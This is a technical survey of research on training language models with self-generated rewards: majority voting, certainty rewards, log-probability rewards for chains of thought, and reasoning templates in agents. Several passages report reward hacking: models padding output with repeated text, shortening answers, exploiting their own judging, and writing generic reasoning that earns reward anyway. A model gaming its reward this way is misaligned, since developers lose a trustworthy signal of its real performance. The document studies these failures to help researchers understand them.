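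Base models can also be too varied. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of the text that models generate with their log loss on human text. The two should match if a model's uncertainty is appropriate. In base models, entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer, because each small mistake became part of the context for the next token. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary prose. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

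*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise found that model outputs were sometimes more varied than the target data and sometimes less, depending on the model and dataset. Developers therefore can't assume that more entropy is better. The final answer to a sum should hardly vary, while diagnoses from incomplete symptoms should vary enough to match the real uncertainty.

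## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence

A developer without an answer key or a judge can still compute a reward from the model's own outputs. Developers who reward confidence hope that the model tends to be right when it is sure, so that they also reward correctness. Training with answer keys or reward models makes a model's answers less varied as a side effect, but a confidence reward rises whenever the answers become less varied, whether or not they are correct.

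*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides self-generated rewards into two families. Certainty rewards use the probabilities the model assigned while writing a single response. Agreement rewards compare the final answers of several responses to the same problem.

| Family | Reward | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Self-certainty | average of KL(U ‖ π_t) over the tokens |
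| Certainty | Token-level entropy | −(average of H(π_t) over the tokens) |
| Certainty | Average log-probability | log P(y) / n |
| Certainty | Sequence probability | P(y) |
| Agreement | Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 |

Here π_t is the model's distribution for token t, H is its entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. P(y) is the probability of the whole response, and n is its length in tokens. The "majority" answer is the most common one, even if fewer than half the responses give it. If eight responses give 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 7 and 3, the three that give 12 earn the reward.

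### How votes compound

He and colleagues analyse majority voting in rounds. In each round the model votes, and training moves it towards the KL-penalised optimum for that vote. Because the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else, the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β):

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, with the rest spread over other answers. With β = 1, the wrong answer rises to 64 per cent after one round, 83 after two and 93 after three. The right answer falls to 18, 8 and then 3 per cent.

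This compounding depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference. If the reference is always the model from before training, the optimum stays at 64 per cent however many rounds there are, because the penalty is always measured from the original 40 per cent. The derivation by He and colleagues uses the current policy as the reference in every round, so the penalty doesn't pull the model back to its starting point.

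The reset describes their experiments reasonably well, because their default runs had no KL penalty. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same exponential update, with the step size in place of 1/β, for natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning that always starts from the current policy. A fixed reference would also give little protection at the settings developers use. With β = 0.005, the odds grow by a factor of e^200, which is enough for the wrong answer to reach almost 100 per cent. When He and colleagues added a penalty of this size, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

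The paper proves that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the same answer wins the vote in every round and every update makes progress. In the main text, progress means only that the probability keeps rising. That isn't quite enough, because a probability that rises from 40 to 45 to 47.5 per cent and so on can level off at 50. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

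Both assumptions held in a test on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses per vote. The most common answer to each problem rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 steps, and the same answer won throughout. Ordinary training uses far fewer responses per vote. If a wrong answer has a probability of 40 per cent and the right one 35 per cent, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36 per cent of groups of eight.

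### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority vote, and another rewarded answers that matched the true answer. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote run at first did as well as the true-answer run and sometimes better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

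The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses, the size of each update and the KL penalty for five kinds of self-generated reward. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The voting run collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A vote among more responses identifies the most common answer more reliably, so training pushes towards that answer more consistently. When the researchers combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

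To see the effect on individual problems, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. The outcome depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

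The claim by He and colleagues that eventual collapse is inevitable goes further than their evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from another model's reasoning, did not collapse during its run. The votes continued to give more than 80 per cent of its responses the same reward as an answer key would have. Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical training, kept improving when rewarded for certainty.

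The time to collapse may still be a useful measurement. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from training with true answers. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to choose a base model, which takes less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match the true ones, which a developer can't check without an answer key.

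### Why accuracy falls after it rises

The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the later fall. Suppose a model answers ten problems. On seven, the right answer is the most common, at 40 per cent of responses. On the other three, a wrong answer is the most common, at 40 per cent, and the right one makes up 20 per cent. A single response is then right 34 per cent of the time on average. If training raises every leading answer to 100 per cent, accuracy rises to 70 per cent and stays there, even though the model is now certain and wrong on three problems. For accuracy to fall again, the right answer has to stop being the most common on some problems where it used to be, and the theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

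Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that right answers sometimes lose these votes. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on majority votes and tracked how often the majority answer was correct. This share kept falling before performance dropped sharply. When they excluded problems where the majority answer was wrong, the models stayed stable, which is good evidence that wrong majority answers cause most of the collapse. But a developer without an answer key can't use this fix, because it requires knowing which majority answers are wrong.

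Sharpening can also damage a model when the votes never change. In an extreme test, He and colleagues collected votes on 1,024 problems once and used them for 1,024 updates. Agreement on those problems reached 100 per cent, while accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of competition problems, which the model had not trained on.

### Very short answers and endless repetition

He et al. found that models failed in different ways under different rewards. Performance declined slowly under self-certainty and majority-voting rewards. Sequence-probability rewards led to very short responses, while rewards based on token-level entropy or average log-probability led the model to fill its responses with repeated text.

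For example, suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of each token in an ordinary response and 99 per cent sure of each token once it starts repeating itself.

| Response | Sequence probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.81 | −0.105 |
| 10 tokens | 0.35 | −0.105 |
| The same 10 tokens, then 90 repeated ones | 0.14 | −0.020 |

Every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1, so the shortest response scores highest. An average over tokens doesn't favor short responses in this way, but the model can raise it by adding tokens that are easy to predict. Repeated text is very easy to predict, so the third response has the highest average even though it adds nothing to the second. Token-level entropy is also an average, so repetition raises the reward based on it in the same way.

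He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability over the response's length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But in their comparison, rewarding this average, which they call trajectory-level entropy, led to repetition, so the change could make responses repetitive instead.

Majority voting avoids both problems because it scores only the final answer, so padding earns nothing. Self-certainty is also an average, so the arithmetic doesn't fully explain why it held up better. He and colleagues think moving away from a uniform distribution is a gentler target than maximising probability directly, but they didn't test this separately.

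The formula doesn't completely determine how training fails, either. Zhang and colleagues tested self-certainty and both of the averaged rewards that led to repetition, and in some of their runs response length suddenly dropped. An averaged reward is the same for short and long responses at equal confidence, so it doesn't prevent a model from becoming brief.

### How much of the early gain is reasoning

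Zhang and colleagues trained several models on 7,500 mathematics problems with these three certainty rewards. Most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their starting level. For Qwen2.5-3B, they measured the correctness and formatting of answers separately on a test of 500 problems.

| Training step | Right answers | Right answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
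| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The paper's text gives 235 correct answers at step 40, but its breakdown by format adds up to 261. A grader that accepted only the required format would have counted 28 more correct answers at step 20 than at the start, although the model solved two fewer problems. At step 40, that grader would have counted one more correct answer than at the start, although the model solved 30 fewer problems.

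The format improved partly because responses got shorter, which left room for a final answer before the length limit. Responses also contained fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words became 37 per cent less frequent in Qwen3-1.7B's responses over 80 steps of training with self-certainty as the reward. A model is often uncertain just before it writes such a word, so rewarding certainty discourages both the word and the change of direction that follows. Zhang and colleagues argue that this at first reduces needless hesitation and later makes the model settle on an answer too soon. The explanation is plausible, but they showed only that the words became rarer as performance changed. They didn't put the words back to see whether accuracy recovered.

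Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Zhang et al. blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with higher initial entropy improved, while those closer to the instruction-tuned model barely did, so they conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. He et al. object that base models start with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapse sooner. These findings are compatible, because a model that often gets the format wrong has more to gain in the first few steps, and this has little to do with how long it can train on its own votes before it collapses.

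### Why training on wrong votes can still work

Some results suggest that training on a problem does more than reinforce the model's most common answer to that problem. If that were all it did, the model's accuracy shouldn't rise above the share of problems on which its most common answer was right before training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment in which training with majority voting took a 7-billion-parameter model past that limit.

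Their explanation is that training on one problem also changes the model's output on others. Each update sums the changes from a whole batch of problems. In a typical batch, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote has little effect even on its own problem. The overall effect depends on whether the wrong votes in a batch change the model in the same direction.

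Suppose each problem contributes one unit of useful change in a shared direction and one unit of error in a direction of its own. In a batch of 100 problems, the useful changes add up to 100, but the errors largely cancel, leaving about 10. In a batch of 400, the totals are 400 and about 20. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would grow as fast as the useful change, and a larger batch would not help.

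Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by calculating the average update under several rewards and comparing its direction with the update from true answers. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Alignment with the true update |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| True rewards, 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
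| True rewards, 20% flipped according to response length | 0.29 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 |
| A learned reward model | 0.98 |
| Response length | −0.42 |

Flipping a fifth of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones nearly destroyed it. Noise and bias in a judge's scores differ in the same way. Self-certainty falls short because a preference for confident wording applies to every problem, whereas a wrong majority answer is usually specific to its problem.

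The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on identical batches, once with majority votes and once with true answers. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps using majority votes on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

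Training with true answers still worked better than training with votes. On the full test of 500 problems, training with votes raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from true answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes, compared with 84.5 per cent with true answers. Training with votes mostly taught the model to give its majority answer in a single response, much as the sharpening account predicts.

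The two accounts probably describe different stages of training. Wilson et al. used short runs and didn't analyse the sharp rise in their model's entropy that began after step 15. They also found that errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. He et al. saw the worst damage much later. Qwen models are also an unusually easy test, since earlier work found that they can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

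### Small datasets and test-time training

Training on very few problems avoids collapse. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. With 32 or 128 problems it stayed stable, but with 512 or more the reward from voting rose while correctness fell. They repeated the runs three times for the three smallest sets and got the same pattern. They hypothesise that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

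This makes voting better suited to test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to the problems it has to answer. When He et al. trained on a competition's 40 problems without using the answers, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on another competition.

Accuracy on other problems rose even when nearly all the training votes were wrong. The researchers chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer led with more than 40 per cent of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them and the model's answers were becoming more unanimous, but its accuracy on two competitions had improved. Better formatting could explain some of that gain, and so could general changes that training produces across problems. The researchers saw something similar when they trained the model on single problems with wrong answers, but they used two problems already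 known to produce gains when the model trained on them directly.

A model can therefore avoid collapse and still lose calibration. On those 32 questions, the model's answers agreed more after training but were still wrong. The same can happen in ordinary test-time training on any question where the model's initial majority answer is wrong, and nobody can identify those questions without an answer key.

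### Adding evidence from outside the model

A limited number of true answers can help a lot if the developer chooses the right problems. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, uses two small classifiers. The first estimates whether each majority vote is correct, and the votes rated most reliable stay in the training data. The second estimates how badly the votes on the remaining problems would mislead training. The developer then obtains true answers for those with the most misleading votes, up to 20 per cent of all problems, and drops the rest of this group from the update.

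The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Votes only | Votes, plus 20% true answers at random | CARE, 20% true answers | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Adding true answers for randomly chosen problems barely helped, because the wrong votes on the other problems stayed in the training data. Training on only those true answers, without the votes, worked better than training on both.

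Some problems don't need an answer key, because a program can run code against tests or check a formal proof, however hard the code or proof was to write. According to He and colleagues, such outside checks are more promising than self-generated rewards because a checker doesn't become less reliable as the model changes.

In their own experiment, a model plays Countdown, a puzzle in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. The model then judges whether its answer is right, and that judgment is the reward. This worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around step 200 the judgments became less accurate, as the model began to exploit its own judging, but they recovered and true performance kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. Because the reward came from the model itself,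 the result depends on checking an answer being much easier than finding one.

### Tasks with nothing to vote on

A plain majority vote won't work on wedding toasts because they contain no short answer to count. EMPO, a method described by He and colleagues, groups responses by meaning and rewards each according to the size of its group. It could in principle work on open-ended text, but the largest group would contain the most common idea, which may not be the best one. If eight out of ten metaphors for time involve a river, each of those would earn 0.8 and a lone original metaphor would earn 0.1.

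Certainty rewards can be computed without extracting an answer, so a developer could apply them to essays unchanged. The incentives towards short or repetitive text would also apply, since they depend only on token probabilities. The early gains are less likely to carry over. In mathematics, a model's most common answer is often right, and fixing the format lets the grader extract it. There is no similar reason to expect the most probable version of an essay to be the best. A little sharpening might still help a base model whose text is too erratic, but a developer couldn't tell from the reward when to stop.

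Judging an essay can be about as hard as writing one, so a model that judges its own essays doesn't have the advantage it had in Countdown. Its preferences would also affect every judgement. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated rewards to fail where errors recur across many prompts, as with a widely held misconception. A preference for confident, familiar prose would be an error of this kind. The experiments measured success on problems with definite answers, so it is unknown how quickly such a preference would do damage.

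## Why chains of thought shrink when no answer can be checked

Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to its own words can lead to repetition. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found this even when each response also had to pass an automated check. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. A developer can keep the model from raising its reward this way by scoring the probability of a text that the model can't change, such as a textbook proof or a lawyer's letter. The model is then rewarded for writing a chain of thought that makes this text more probable.

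### Rewarding a chain for predicting a reference text

The reward is log π(a*|p,z), where p is the prompt, z is the chain of thought and a* is the reference text. The training program computes this by putting the reference text where the model's own answer would go and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The program therefore doesn't need to sample or check an answer.

The logarithm is essential for long texts because their plain probability is almost zero. Suppose a better chain raises the probability of each token in a 200-token letter from 50 to 51 per cent. The letter becomes about 50 times as probable, but its probability rises by only 3 in 10^59, so the better chain has almost no advantage over the others. Dividing by the group's standard deviation wouldn't help in practice, because the small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero is far larger than the difference.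 The log-probability, however, rises from −138.6 to −134.7, which is easily large enough for training to use.

In a sum of logarithms, a single token with a probability of one in a million subtracts 13.8, as much as 20 tokens at 50 per cent. One unusual name in the reference can therefore outweigh a good deal of useful reasoning. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) clips the score to limit such losses.

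The model's parameters affect the log-probability reward in two ways, so each update has two parts:

log π(a*|p,z) · ∇log π(z|p) + ∇log π(a*|p,z)

Here ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The first part is standard reinforcement learning, which favours chains that score above the average for their prompt. The second part trains the model to write the reference text after whatever chain it has produced. Ordinary fine-tuning does the same without a chain, so if the chain becomes empty, only ordinary fine-tuning remains.

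### What happened on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards on two small chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They used four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain math problems with short answers. NuminaProof, with about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, with about 50,000 general instructions and replies, have mostly long answers that no program can check.

On the long answers, the log-probability reward nearly eliminated the chain of thought. The table compares training with this reward to ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the models to write the reference text straight after the prompt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference text, so lower is better.

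| Model and dataset | Chain before training | Chain after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 tokens | 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 tokens | 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 tokens | 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 tokens | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The lengths include formatting, so a response with no chain counts as 5 tokens. The models therefore ended up writing almost no reasoning, and they predicted the reference texts exactly as well as models that had never been asked to reason.

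With the plain probability as the reward, Llama learned nothing on proofs, so its chains stayed at about 470 tokens and its perplexity didn't change. Like the logarithm, the average probability of the individual tokens removes chains when used as the reward. This average stays well above zero on long texts, and rewarding it cut Llama's chains on proofs to 9 tokens.

The chains of thought didn't help the models predict the reference proofs, but nobody graded the proofs the models write themselves. A model could predict reference proofs as well as an ordinarily fine-tuned one does, yet write better or worse proofs than that model.

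### Perplexity and confident mistakes in mathematics

On mathematics, the same reward made chains shorter at first, but they later grew again. Qwen's chains on DeepScaleR averaged 218 tokens before training and 533 afterwards. Training used groups of 32 chains per problem on mathematics and groups of four on long answers. This doesn't explain the difference in chain length, because the final chains on mathematics were also long with groups of four.

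The mathematics runs also show how the choice of reward affects confidence. For one reference answer of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−log π(a*|p,z) / n)

A perplexity of 2 means the model predicted the reference about as well as if it had given each token a probability of one half. To calculate perplexity for a whole dataset, Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the log-probability per token over all the answers, then took the exponential.

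The next table gives their results for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Greedy accuracy comes from always taking the most probable next token of the answer, and sampled accuracy from drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 11.0% | 13.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no chain | 11.5% | 6.5% | 2.1 |
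| Reward for right answers | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.9 |
| Plain probability | 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.3 |
| Log-probability | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.8 |

The reward for right answers was a version of the usual 1/0 reward that gave a little credit for wrong answers in the required format. It produced about the same greedy accuracy as the log-probability reward but far higher perplexity, equivalent to a probability of about 3 per cent per reference token, compared with 56 per cent for the log-probability reward.

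A 1/0 reward hardly distinguishes between giving the right answer a probability of 1 per cent and giving it zero. Under the log-probability reward, the reward is −4.6 in the first case and negative infinity in the second, so a model trained on it learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

This also explains its lower accuracy when sampled. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on every problem, it is always right when it picks the most probable answer but right only 60 per cent of the time when it samples. The model trained on right answers did equally well either way. This suggests that by the end of its chain it assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, which is severe overconfidence for a model that was right less than 40 per cent of the time.

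Some of the gap in perplexity arises because the measure uses one chain at a time. When the researchers averaged the reference answer's probability over 32 chains, perplexity fell from 34.9 to about 11 for the model trained on right answers and hardly changed for the other model. The first model's chains evidently led to different answers, with high confidence in each. Asking such a model the same question several times would reveal some uncertainty that can't be seen in a single response.

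Perplexity, though, depends on knowledge and on matching the exact form of the reference as well as on calibration. The fine-tuned model without a chain, for example, had a perplexity of 2.1 but got only 11.5 per cent of problems right. Qwen on DeepScaleR was also the only one of four cases in which rewarding right answers raised perplexity. But in all four, the log-probability reward lowered perplexity to between 1.5 and 2.3, while the reward for right answers left it above 8.

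### Why the chain disappears

The first reason is that shorter chains scored better from the start. Before training, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had Llama write 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems. Among chains for the same problem, the shorter ones tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability, both on MATH and on proofs. The training algorithm compares chains for the same problem, so it would favour shorter ones at first. On MATH, the plain probability of the reference answer had a slightly positive correlation with length, and chains didn't shrink when it was used as the reward.

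Before this training, the model predicted the reference answer better when the answer came directly after the question than when a chain of thought separated them. A chat model has seen many replies that immediately follow a question, so a few hundred tokens of its own reasoning in between may make the answer harder to predict.

A useful chain of thought can earn less reward than an empty one. Suppose a 200-token proof has 10 tokens at which the author chooses a method, and a chain doubles the probability of each. That adds 10 × log 2, or 6.9, to the reward. But if the chain also makes each of the other 190 tokens 4 per cent less probable, it subtracts 7.8, which outweighs the gain. A short numerical answer has few tokens that a chain could make less probable in this way, and a chain that works out the number can raise its probability from almost zero to nearly 1.

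Proofs may also differ from sums because the first lines of a reference proof reveal the author's method, and the model sees those lines when it predicts the later tokens. A chain that found the method in advance then helps little with the rest, and a chain that found a different valid proof may make the reference less probable. This inference from the formula fits the results, but nobody has tested it separately.

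Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two other explanations. Long chains may take longer to train because it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens improved the result. This could explain the dip and recovery on mathematics, but not the absence of a dip under the plain probability. Alternatively, a model may be able to reason internally while writing a long answer, but not in an answer of only a few tokens. They propose testing this with answers of intermediate length.

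A heavier KL penalty kept the chains long, as did a penalty for every token by which a chain fell short of a set length, but both made the models worse at predicting the reference texts. Forcing the models to write more therefore didn't make what they wrote useful. The result is also evidence against the idea that long chains only needed protection early in training.

To address this handicap, the researchers gave the model a "warm start". They had the untrained Llama write a chain for each proof, then trained it to predict the reference proof after that chain, without training it on the chain itself. When reinforcement learning began from this model, its chains still shortened but settled at 100 to 200 tokens. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore caused part of the collapse. But perplexity stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the remaining chains brought no measurable benefit.

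Ordinary fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, can remove written reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning reasoning models on data without chains of thought can quickly stop them from producing complete ones. Leaving selected tokens out of the loss largely prevented this. The usual measures of final answers mostly failed to detect the problem, so developers have to check the chains too.

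### Gains from longer training

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, report that chains of thought can eventually help with proofs. Their method, Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization (JEPO), bases the reward for a group of chains on the average probability they give the reference answer, and takes the logarithm only after averaging. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. Suppose one chain gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The model's overall chance of producing the reference is 0.5, which has a logarithm of −0.69. Averaging their logarithms instead gives −1.20, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.30. JEPO's estimate gets closer to the true value as the group grows.

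Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were trained on proofs from a set of about 58,000. After the same number of passes through the data, both models predicted unseen proofs better with JEPO than with ordinary fine-tuning, and their final performance was also better.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried JEPO. Llama's chains of thought on proofs fell to 34 tokens, and its perplexity was the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the different outcome to how Tang and colleagues trained, which was about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. That may be right, but Tang and colleagues also used larger models, and no experiment has varied training and model size separately.

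Much of the improvement on proofs came from the supervised part of the update. When Tang and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter model's training, performance on unseen proofs stopped improving at a worse level. On short mathematical answers, they got better results by giving this part little weight. They suspect that a larger weight teaches the model to memorise the answer even after a poor chain. They describe the chains for proofs as high-level outlines, which leave most of the proof to be written.

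As in the smaller study, Tang and colleagues measured success on proofs by how well the models predicted reference texts. They didn't grade newly written proofs because even the best models at the time were poor judges of them. JEPO is evidence that chains of thought can be useful for long answers, but the benefit may require far more computing than it does in mathematics with short answers.

### Chains trained with a reward model

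A reward model, like a reference text, can be used to train reasoning without an answer key. Bhaskar and colleagues had models think before replying to everyday requests and used a reward model to score the replies, a method they call reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The score depends only on the reply, so the target is open-ended and the reward is outcome-only.

The researchers began with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each in a base and a chat version. In most runs, they first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a plan and then a response. Reinforcement learning followed on about 7,500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For every thinking model, they trained a counterpart the same way but without the plans, which makes the comparison unusually good at isolating the effect of thinking.

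The table shows the results with GRPO. The chat score is an average over three benchmarks. Judge models score both the chat replies and the creative writing.

| Starting model | Chat, without thinking | Chat, with thinking | Creative writing, without | Creative writing, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat version | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen, chat version | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
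| Llama, base | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen, base | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama, base, no imitation stage | 9.8 | 15.6 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, base, no imitation stage | 23.5 | 29.0 | 50.7 | 54.0 |

Thinking improved the chat score in all six comparisons, and the chains of thought didn't collapse. In the Llama run without an imitation stage, both the chains and the replies grew longer during training.

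The advantage of thinking sometimes existed before reinforcement learning. For the base version of Llama, thinking added 4.4 points after imitation alone and 3.3 points after reinforcement learning. For the chat version, the gain grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points. The runs without an imitation stage are the clearest evidence that the reward can teach useful thinking, because thinking brought no benefit in those runs before training.

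The content of the chains also changed. After imitation, the chat version of Llama tended to plan a reply as a checklist of sections. After reinforcement learning, it more often listed the user's constraints first, grouped related ideas, and revised earlier parts of the plan.

The evidence that thinking helps is weaker for creative writing than for chat. With GRPO and the Gemini examples, thinking lowered the base Llama's writing score under all three reward models tested, and the drop was largest, from 71.2 to 63.3, with the weakest reward model. Thinking also didn't help in mathematics, where the thinking models did about as well as their non-thinking counterparts and sometimes worse. Judge models can give high scores to the same kinds of responses as a reward model, so some of the improvement in chat may be stylistic. Two of the three chat benchmarks correct for length or style, which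 makes style less likely to explain the whole gain.

### How both findings can hold

A log-probability reward and a reward model can score the same chain of thought differently. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and the model's chain comes up with a better opening joke than the one in the reference toast. Under the log-probability reward, this chain probably does worse than an empty one, because the model is scored on the fixed reference toast and the chain makes that text less likely. With a reward model, the toast being scored is the model's own, so it can include the new joke, which may raise the score.

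With the log-probability objective, the model can also improve without any chain, because the supervised part of the objective trains it directly on the reference text. RLMT has no reference text to imitate at this stage, so the model improves only by writing replies that score higher. Training makes those replies more likely, along with the chains that led to them.

The studies also used different measures, one of how well a model predicts an existing text and the other of how much judges like a new one. Chains of thought could make judges like a text more without improving prediction. The RLMT models were also more than twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward as the cause. It does show that chains of thought don't always shrink when there is no answer key.

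Whether reasoning helps with open-ended writing may depend on what the reasoning contains. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues that chains of thought help in mathematics and programming by helping the model choose among plausible next steps towards a small set of valid answers. It acknowledges that this theory may not fully cover creative writing, which has many acceptable answers. *R2-Write* (2026) found that leading reasoning models mostly plan when given writing tasks. They seldom check their work or abandon a bad idea, both of which are important in mathematics.

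*R2-Write* argues that some aspects of writing can be checked, such as whether a piece has strayed from the request, even though taste can't. Adding explicit reflection and revision to the chains of thought improved scores on several writing and research benchmarks.

*SARL* (2026) instead rewards the structure of the chain, with no reference text or preference score. This training raised a model's score on the chat benchmark WildBench from 29.9 to 40.3. The baseline is the same model before training, so unlike the matched comparisons in RLMT, this result doesn't show how much the thinking itself contributed.

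## How agents come to reason in templates

When a model solves a mathematics problem, its chain of thought leads to one answer, which training scores at once. An agent is a language model that works in turns, and its reward can come much later. At each turn it reads the current state of a task, writes some reasoning and takes an action that changes the state. A shopping agent might search, open a product page and choose a size before it buys anything. If the reward depends only on the purchase, GRPO gives every turn the same advantage, whether or not the reasoning at that turn made sense.

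*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In one attempt, the agent wrote that it had reached the target and needed to push it, although only boxes can be pushed. It solved the puzzle two turns later anyway, so training could reinforce the muddled reasoning along with the moves. The reasoning affected the reward only through a penalty of 0.1 for leaving it out or formatting it wrongly, so training favoured writing some reasoning whether or not it was useful.

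Suppose an agent is handling a return for a clothes shop. The page shows that the customer bought a jacket 40 days ago, and that the shop gives refunds for 30 days and store credit for 60. The agent might write:

"The purchase was 40 days ago, so it's too late for a refund, but store credit is still available. I'll open the credit form."

Or it might write:

"I should read the page carefully, compare the available options and choose the one that best meets the customer's request."

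Generic reasoning would fit any page in the shop, but it earns the same reward as reasoning about the current page if the agent clicks on the credit form in both cases. On another attempt, the agent might write "Let me weigh up the choices and take the most suitable next step", which changes the wording but still doesn't use anything on the page.

### The echo trap

RAGEN trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks. In one, the agent chose between two gambling machines called Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, it compared what the names might suggest about the payouts. After 150 steps, it mostly wrote variations on "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon." Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training makes rewarded wording more common, so the next batch contains more of it to reward. Dragon paid more on average (0.25 compared with 0.15), so a fixed preference for it was not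 in itself a mistake.

A drop in the spread of rewards was sometimes an early sign of collapse. In one run of FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice, the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same puzzle fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. But in Sokoban, both fell together at around step 10. Reasoning also became shorter, going from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps on Sokoban.

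### Why entropy misses template collapse

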